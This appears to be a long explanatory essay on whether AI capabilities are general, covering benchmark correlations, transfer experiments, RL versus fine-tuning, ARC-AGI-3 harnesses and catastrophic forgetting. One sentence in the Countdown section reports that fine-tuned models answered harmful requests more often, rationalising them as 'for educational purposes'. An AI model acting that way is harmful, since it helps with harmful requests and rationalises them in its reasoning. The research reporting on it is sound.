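Krakauer argues that AI models became more specialised as they improved. He analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation. After he removed it, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he takes as a sign that the general factor hides specialised abilities. But any five tests would give a similar figure. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so after its removal each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, which makes the average correlation about −0.25.

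He also reports that the first component's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for models released from September 2024 onward. The later figure comes from only four models, and with that few, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a change.

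### Four laboratories

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that ability in one field helps in another. Suppose four laboratories each train a model in mathematics and law. The first gives its model 1 unit of training in each subject, the second 2, the third 3 and the fourth 4. Each unit adds 10 points in its own subject and nothing in the other. The models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 in both subjects, so the correlation is 1 and a single component accounts for all the variation.

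If the first laboratory then spent 3 more units on mathematics, its model's mathematics score would rise from 10 to 40 and its law score would stay at 10. The two scores moved together only because the laboratories that spent more on one subject also spent more on the other. Four laboratories whose training improved a shared core could produce the same original scores, so we can't tell from those scores whether training improved a shared core or each subject separately.

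The correlation would remain high even if one laboratory had different priorities. If the second laboratory moved one unit from law to mathematics, its model would score 30 in mathematics and 10 in law. The correlation across the four models would fall to 0.75, but one component would still account for 88% of the variation, even though training in one subject would not help with the other.

Epoch AI describes the same problem using two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. The real world could lie anywhere between these extremes.

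Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries to be stronger evidence. But developers might spend this way even if training in one industry helped a lot in others, since direct training could still be the quickest way to improve.

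Researchers can try to remove the effect of spending by comparing models that are alike in other ways. Later models generally cost more to develop, so Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so general improvement over time can't explain most of it. But this doesn't remove differences in spending between models released at the same time, because laboratories can have very different budgets.

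Kearns (2026) made a similar adjustment for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used 19 sets of tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on these sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after the adjustment. He argues that the dominant factor in the scores, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share, partly reflects model size.

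Kearns prefers a statistical model that includes size and divides most of the shared variation between two factors (41% and 36%). But size doesn't seem to have caused the split, because he got almost the same result (41% and 37%) when he left size out and only changed the scale of the scores from percentages to the logarithm of the odds of success. So whether AI models appear to have one main ability or two can depend on the scale, as the shape of growth did in the models of reinvestment.

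Adjusting for size can also remove one of the shared causes that researchers are looking for, since a larger network may make a model better at everything, as Alexander's comparison with steroids suggests. Without the adjustment, though, the effect of size is mixed with the effects of broad spending. The correlations that remain after adjustment might come from a common core, from laboratories that buy good data in every subject, or from both.

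### Which benchmarks and which models

Psychologists can find nearly the same g with very different sets of tests. AI researchers have a less varied collection of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say theirs probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate index for that field (*Domain-specific ECI*). If a field is missing from the benchmarks, poor performance in it can't lower the correlations.

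The choice of benchmarks can also give some abilities too much weight. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence without adding any information. A selection effect works in the other direction, since benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention.

Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models compared. Epoch AI analyzed its own benchmark collection and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The figures were similar for pairs in the same field and pairs in different fields. It warns that correlations tend to be higher when a benchmark covers models from many years. A 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost anything, but models released within a few months of each other might rank differently from one benchmark to the next.

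Another problem is contamination, in which a model's training data include the test questions, so the model can repeat memorised answers. A model trained on a very large collection of web pages might pick up answers to many benchmarks and do better on all of them, which would look like a general ability. If the training data included answers to only one benchmark, that benchmark would instead correlate less with the others. Kearns also cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems, which shouldn't matter, substantially changed models' scores.

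Epoch AI suggests testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether general capability still predicts the scores. This would be a much better test than another mathematics benchmark. But outsiders don't know what developers put in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

### Uneven performance

A single number can also hide large differences between fields. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, devised a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions. For tasks that involve operating a computer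 through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Time horizons were growing in every field METR could measure, but at different speeds. They doubled every two to six months in software, mathematics and science, and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, but were roughly two years behind. These are rough estimates, because many of the benchmarks had no records of how long people took, and only a few covered computer use.

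A model may have a short horizon in the new field even if its planning carries over. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures that its creators examined. A model could plan the whole task correctly and still fail by clicking the wrong button. METR suggests that such errors may explain the short horizon, but notes that models also did badly on a benchmark where they could read the structure of a web page directly.

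The figures for 2025 are out of date, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls AI capabilities "jagged" and still expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's 2025 comparison also leaves out most of the skills involved in nursing and management, so it would be of limited use to the hospital.

Models can also perform unevenly across fields that seem closely related. Programming and mathematics both require careful formal reasoning, yet the Claude models in Epoch AI's analysis were much stronger at programming than at advanced mathematics. Separate indices for these fields make such differences easier to see. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall record suggests. These indices can't show whether models are improving faster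 at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with repeated attempts. The first results suggested that they struggle to. A model could therefore answer difficult questions in many subjects and still learn little from playing the same game repeatedly.

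The correlations are still useful for choosing a model. If the hospital is choosing between two language models for planning nursing shifts, and nobody has tested either on rotas, the one with the higher ECI is probably the better choice, whether its developer improved a common core or trained it separately in every subject. This supports generality only in the limited sense that performance on different tasks tends to rise together. The index compares finished models, so it provides little evidence about redeployment, such as how much work the hospital would save by retraining the flood system.

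## Experiments on transfer: does training on one task help with another?

An experiment can separate causes that are mixed together in a correlation. To test for transfer, researchers train one group on a first task, then compare it on a second task with a group that didn't get that training. Psychologists have studied people in roughly this way for over a century. AI researchers can make a closer comparison, because they can give different training to two copies of the same model.

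### Rectangles, chess and music

In 1901 many teachers believed that subjects such as Latin exercised the mind in general. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions*. A few people practised estimating the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres until they were much more accurate. They improved 44% as much on other shapes of the same size as on the practised rectangles, and 30% as much on larger rectangles. In another experiment, practice estimating the lengths of lines up to an inch and a half long cut people's errors to about a quarter of what they had been, but didn't help them with lines of 6 to 12 inches.

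Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. For example, someone who learns that they always overestimate areas by 10% can make the same correction for a triangle. Their experiments were small and had no untrained group for comparison, but later research on people has mostly supported their conclusion.

Much of that research asks whether demanding hobbies make children cleverer. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have pooled the results of many of these studies in several meta-analyses. They pay particular attention to whether a study had an active control group, meaning children who spent the same time on another new activity. Without such a group, chess lessons might appear to work only because the children enjoyed the attention or expected to improve.

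In a 2016 meta-analysis of 24 studies, Sala and Gobet found that children who learned chess scored an average of 0.34 standard deviations higher on school and cognitive tests, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. But hardly any of the studies had an active control group. Sala and Gobet then ran an experiment with 233 schoolchildren, in which some had 25 hours of chess, some played draughts and the rest had neither. The three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving.

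A 2020 meta-analysis of music training covered 54 studies and almost 7,000 children. The benefit was about 0.2 standard deviations in studies with neither random allocation nor an active control group, and about zero once the researchers accounted for the quality of the study design. Another meta-analysis by the same researchers that year found that training children's working memory (the ability to hold several things in mind at once) improved their performance on other memory tasks, especially those that resembled the training. In studies with active controls, the average effect on intelligence, mathematics and language was 0.001 standard deviations.

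### Why schooling helps

Schooling raises scores on intelligence tests. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. The studies used three methods to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of cleverer children to stay in school longer.

| Comparison | Gain from one more year of school |
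|---|---|
| People with the same test scores before the extra schooling | 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a law raised the school-leaving age | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The third figure comes from children who were still at school or had only recently left, so some of that gain may fade. But the first two suggest that some benefits do last.

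Part of the difference from chess is the amount of training. A school year has perhaps 900 hours of lessons, 36 times as many as the chess course. Schooling is also much broader. Children learn to read, calculate, classify things and follow written instructions, and an intelligence test uses all of these. School could therefore raise scores by teaching many elements that the tests share, without strengthening any single general capacity. An earlier study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary supports this explanation. Among about 1,100 Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70, extra schooling was associated with higher scores on particular tests rather than with a higher *g*.

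Reading helps people learn almost everything else, because they use the same skills to study history, chemistry or the manual for a new machine. This makes reading much closer to general capital than chess is, even if it improves only the ability to deal with text.

### How much data pretraining replaces

Language models get a similar broad start from pretraining. Danny Hernandez and colleagues measured its value in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They trained some models on Python programs from scratch and others on English text first, then worked out how much extra Python the first kind would need to catch up. When Python was scarce, the answer followed the formula

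D<sub>T</sub> = k × D<sub>F</sub><sup>α</sup> × N<sup>β</sup>

D<sub>T</sub> is the amount of Python that pretraining replaces and D<sub>F</sub> is the amount the model gets, both in characters. N is the number of its weights. For pretraining on English, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Suppose the model has 100 million weights and gets 10 million characters of Python. Pretraining replaces 19,000 × 18.2 × 1,096, or about 380 million, further characters, so the model performs as if it had seen 39 times as much Python. With 100 million characters of Python, pretraining replaces about 570 million, and the multiple falls to under 7. Relative to the data available, pretraining helps most when data on the new task is scarce.

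The saving also depended on the pretraining data. When half of it consisted of programs in other languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the same example, pretraining would replace about 1.1 billion characters instead of 380 million. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected this, since Python has more in common with other programming languages than with novels.

Of the language-model experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to answering the hospital's question, because it measures redeployment by the data saved. It doesn't count the cost of pretraining, but that cost matters less if an owner can spread it over many tasks. Small pretrained models also sometimes did worse than models trained from scratch when Python data was plentiful, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called ossification.

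### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers usually train a pretrained model further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those with the right answer. Mathematics is a popular subject for both because answers are easy to check.

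Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on three groups of four tests.

| Tests | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
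| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The table has 51.0 where the paper prints 60.0, because the four scores listed in the paper average 51.0.) Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found the same pattern. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained on worked solutions often lost some of them.

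Most of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and to 68.6 with fine-tuning. On the remaining three tests, the average rose from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 with fine-tuning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics harms performance on other tasks less than fine-tuning does, but that gains outside mathematics are limited.

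Later experiments suggest that fine-tuning did badly partly because there was too little of it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the result by training a model for one pass through its data. They then trained it for eight passes. Its scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and rose above where they had started. The table compares different training data for the same model.

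| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with all the reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, with only the final write-up | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown, with all the reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 3, 5 and 9 (3 × 5 + 9). It involves no science, yet training on it raised the science score by 9 points. Ren and colleagues think the model learned habits such as checking a result and going back when an approach fails. These habits would be the elements that Countdown and chemistry share.

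The habits helped most when the model already had a lot of knowledge. A smaller model in the same family gained only 2 points in science from training on Countdown, and the weakest models copied the length of the solutions without learning to reason better. The habits also carried over in unwanted ways. After training on full reasoning, models answered harmful requests more often, sometimes after stating in their reasoning that the request was "for educational purposes".

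Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that the comparison was also unfair because reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, whereas fine-tuning had used one correct solution. In their experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning matched this once it used as many samples, about 138,000, even though 98,000 of them had wrong final answers. A mixture of samples from two models did better still, but 90% of it came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning contributed to the result.

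Some of the apparent gains and losses outside mathematics may come from learning or forgetting how to present an answer. Hou and colleagues' untrained model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, about what guessing would achieve. One of their fine-tuned models scored 1.1%. A model can hardly do that much worse than chance unless it usually fails to give an answer that the marking program can read. Likewise, Huan and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 2.3% on a test of yes-or-no questions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that as few as ten examples with corrupted content can substantially improve reasoning scores, which also suggests that format matters a great deal.

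Format can't explain all of the improvement, because Ren and colleagues' model already scored 61.8% on MMLU-Pro before training and reached 74.4% after it. So mathematics training can improve reasoning in other subjects, at least in a capable model, but the average gains in these studies probably overstate the effect.

### Which subjects help which

Transfer also depends on the field. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected problems in six fields: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables. They trained copies of the same model, each on 3,000 problems from a single field, and tested each copy on all six.

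The model improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields. It improved little in the remaining three fields unless it trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a great deal of mathematics, programming and science during pretraining, so almost any practice at reasoning helped it use what it knew. They didn't vary the pretraining, so this remains a hypothesis. *When Domains Interact* (2026) later found a similar difference, with logic and puzzles gaining much less from training in other fields than mathematics and science did.

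A copy trained on all six fields did about as well in each as a copy trained only on that field, and sometimes better. It trained on 18,000 problems instead of 3,000, but adding the other fields at least didn't hurt its performance much in any one. This counts against Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that spreading effort over many tasks leaves less for each, though six kinds of reasoning problem are not a very wide range.

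Harder practice sometimes made transfer worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on simple programming problems was 73.1, compared with 82.3 after the mixture. In *When Domains Interact*, the order of training determined whether mathematics helped with science. Training on mathematics before science raised the science score by 2.5 points compared with science alone, whereas training on mathematics afterwards lowered it by 12.9.

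Cheng and colleagues also report results on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. Their 7-billion-weight model, trained on all six fields, scored 39.4, while three similar models trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1.0 or less. But the test gives partial credit, so even random answers in the right form should have scored above 1.0. The three models may be better at the puzzles than their scores suggest and may have failed to fill in the grid as required.

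*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests whether skill at prediction also transfers. Alibaba's researchers trained a model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands, and its score on this task rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Without further training, its score also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on predicting what would happen in software projects, and from 20.2 to 32.0 on predicting search results. The researchers conclude that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. But the gains on the other tasks appeared within the first ten steps of training, and the model had not been trained to predict environments before. It may have quickly learned what kind of answer these questions required, and only then improved its understanding of environments.

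### New abilities or old ones

If almost any practice makes a model better at science, the practice may be drawing out ability the model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly works this way in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

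In one of the study's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems that the model solved on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Across the study's tests in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained models did better with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

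Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but it can now solve only the first problem.

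Yue and colleagues read an original model's solutions to 25 hard problems that it had rarely answered correctly, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, which suggests its correct answers weren't just luck. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that trained models wrote. In contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's output let the model solve problems it hadn't solved in any number of attempts they tried.

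Other researchers have found both support and exceptions. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning usually makes a model lose more solvable problems than it gains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes which answers a model gives but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors mostly unchanged. But Cheng and colleagues found that the result varied with model size. On competition mathematics, their original 7-billion-weight model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the original 32-billion-weight model never did.

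The clearest exceptions come from unusual tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model failed every problem in a family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. If the original model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, so its success rate was probably below 0.03%. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works with images could initially solve mazes of up to two steps, but none of five or more, even in 512 attempts. It could solve mazes of about six steps after training.

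*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of this evidence. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will complete the whole solution in about 0.1% of attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will complete the solution in about 35% of attempts, without having learned any new kind of step.

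A model whose pass@256 falls may still have learned to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. When the researchers let the model learn only from problems it had failed in all eight attempts at that stage, pass@256 rose. The decline may therefore come largely from too much practice on problems the model could already solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reasonably concludes that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable but can add new ones near the edge of what a model can do.

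So when mathematics training improves a model's performance in science in a transfer experiment, the model may be using scientific knowledge from pretraining more reliably and carrying over little of the mathematics. That is still useful to the developer, because training on one subject improves two. But the gain would depend on knowledge the model already had from pretraining, and further mathematics practice would help less and less once the model was using that knowledge well.

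### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test should measure how efficiently a system learns, and not how much it can already do. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account prior knowledge, experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. If we leave out some weights and averages, his formula gives a system credit on each task of

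difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems learn to plan a hospital's nursing shifts equally well, one from 10 weeks of old rotas and the other from 500. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent. If the first had already studied 40 other hospitals, the formula gives it less credit for learning quickly.

Chollet's measure discounts the benefit of what a system already knows, to isolate its ability to learn. If we treat intelligence as capital, this benefit counts, because an owner who redeploys a system gains when its earlier training helps it learn a new task quickly. So a system could be easy to redeploy and still score poorly on Chollet's measure.

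Chollet built a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test his idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles rely only on very basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object, so studying a particular subject gives little advantage. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and make a plan. The score is based on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people take, so it measures experience within the game, as Chollet's formula requires.

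### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that people can solve every game. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30%. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

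The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness sends the model each screen of the game, passes on the model's moves and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

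OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again from its past moves and brief notes. In long games, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own September runs confirm that the harness makes a large difference.

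In those runs, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with no extra reasoning before its moves, but only 62.7% in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Keeping what it had already worked out evidently helped more than thinking longer about each move. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so its trained skill alone didn't determine how well the system learned a new game.

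The gap also matters for measuring progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for a few months. The Provider Adapter harness seems fairer for comparison with people, because human players can also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

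With that harness and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain clearly more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra also built up its understanding within a game. When researchers let it write programs for one maze game, it first wrote one to find routes, then added one to fight guards, and later one to predict how patrols would move.

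This is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games quickly. It is weaker evidence of intelligence as Chollet defines it, because the score measures only one of the two quantities in the denominator of his formula. OpenAI hasn't said how much practice Astra had at similar games during training. Twenty-five of the games are public, and a developer could make thousands more like them to train on. Astra might learn quickly because it has a good general method of learning, or because many earlier games had a lot in common with the new ones. The reason hardly matters if Astra is redeployed to another game, but it matters a great deal if Astra is redeployed to a hospital. ARC Prize itself cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

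### How far skills carry

Transfer between similar tasks is well established, both in people estimating areas and in models learning a programming language. Capable language models also transfer what they learn to moderately different tasks, such as from mathematics to science, although the size of the effect is uncertain. Controlled studies of people trained in chess, music or memory have found essentially no transfer to moderately different tasks, but years of broad schooling do help.

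Subjects that people consider similar may not be similar for a model. Mathematics training improved models more in science than in logic, although a teacher would probably consider logic puzzles closer to mathematics than chemistry is. If Cheng and colleagues are right, the gain depends on how much the model has already learned about the second subject. The flood system, which was trained only on rivers, would then improve little on nursing shifts however much extra forecasting practice it had, while a language model trained on text about hospitals might improve somewhat.

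None of these experiments tests transfer from a narrow skill to open-ended work such as running a hospital, where goals conflict and nobody can immediately mark an answer right or wrong. Most also report test scores, which don't measure how much work a model's earlier training would save. The hospital could measure this by giving the same staffing records to the flood system and an untrained copy of it, then counting how many weeks of records each needed to produce usable plans.

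## Experiments on accumulation: do learning systems keep what they learn?

Neural networks often lose earlier skills when they learn something new, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the hospital retrains the flood system on its staffing records, the system may therefore lose some of its ability to forecast floods.

### Why a network forgets

For example, a tiny network might have two weights, u and v. It multiplies its first input by u and its second by v, then adds the results. On the flood task, the inputs are 2 and 1 and the right answer is 10. Training has set u to 4 and v to 2, so the network outputs 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. On the hospital task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 2, but the network outputs 1 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 6.

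1. Training on the hospital task finds that the answer is 4 too high. Both inputs are 1, so it lowers both weights equally.
2. When u reaches 2 and v reaches 0, the hospital answer is right and training stops.
3. The network now answers 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 on the flood task, instead of 10.

The training data contained nothing about rivers, so training did nothing to prevent the loss. Yet the network could have done both tasks, since u = 8 and v = −6 would get both answers right. Large networks also forget because many tasks use the same weights. This sharing also allows skill at one task to help with another.

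In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a small network taught to add 1 to single digits lost those sums when it was then taught to add 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a 1999 review by Robert French, describes a second experiment, closer to earlier memory studies on people, in which the forgetting was again sudden rather than gradual.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) introduced a well-known remedy called elastic weight consolidation. After the network learns a first task, the method estimates how much each weight matters to that task. While the network learns a second task, the method penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that importance and to the square of the change.

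In the small example, a change in u affects the flood answer twice as much as the same change in v, so the method counts u as four times as important. If the hospital answer still has to be exactly right, the weights end at u = 3.2 and v = −1.2. The flood answer is then 5.2, better than 4 but still far from 10. The method treats each weight separately, so it misses the solution in which two large changes cancel out. Larger networks usually have more weights that the old task hardly uses. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting on simple image tasks, though the network learns new ones slightly less well.

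### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, and in each task the network had to tell apart a new pair of categories, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling accuracy on new tasks meant the networks were learning less well. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels.

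In a second test, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same kinds. Earlier training helped at first, but after about 40 kinds it lowered the network's accuracy, which by the end was 5% below the new network's. Forgetting wasn't the cause, because the network kept training on the old kinds as new ones were added.

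In the most severe failure, a simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Even when the floor never changed, the ant improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time. Most units in the network controlling the ant had become inactive, and the network's weights had grown steadily larger.

Dohare and colleagues prevented this decline in the image tests by continually resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values. A simpler method, which keeps all the weights small, let a network keep improving at learning new ImageNet pairs for at least 5,000 tasks. So the decline isn't inevitable, and past practice can make later learning easier over thousands of tasks.

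*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same kind of decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, and it appeared earlier in the smaller ones. Commercial models are far bigger, so their decline might come much later or not matter in practice.

### Does reinforcement learning prevent forgetting?

A language model can forget much less when it learns a new task by reinforcement learning than by supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, with a model of 3 billion weights. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions by each method to compare versions that were equally good at the new task. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning caused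 large losses on them as the model improved at the new task.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They tested this with a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and had to output any even digit if it was even, or any odd digit if it was odd.

Suppose a network is given an even digit and answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% of the time and an odd digit 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it can remove the odd ones and leave "4" at 75% and "8" at 25%. If every fine-tuning label is "8", fine-tuning must also remove "4", the network's most likely answer. Shenfeld and colleagues measure such changes with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. By one version of this measure, the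 change is 0.22 for reinforcement learning and 1.61 for fine-tuning.

The size of this change accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned on labels chosen to require the smallest possible change, and this caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so rewards aren't needed to limit forgetting. Reinforcement learning seems to have its advantage because it trains the model on its own answers, which keeps it near its starting point. The researchers don't know why larger changes disrupt old skills, and they didn't test the largest models.

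*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) supports the main finding in robot models that learned a series of tasks. The models forgot little when the method combined a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the model's own actions, and a technique that trains only a small set of added weights. Catastrophic forgetting returned when any one of the three was removed.

However, in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests understated forgetting. Some used old datasets that the model might have seen in pretraining, and others used very few kinds of task. They trained a model that handles images and text on five recent tasks, one after another: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy across the five tasks.

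| Training method | Just after training on each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Their own method (CPO) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Models trained with GRPO and GSPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning, forgot less than fine-tuned models, as *RL's Razor* would predict, but they still forgot a lot. After the full sequence, the GRPO model was worse at navigation than before any training.

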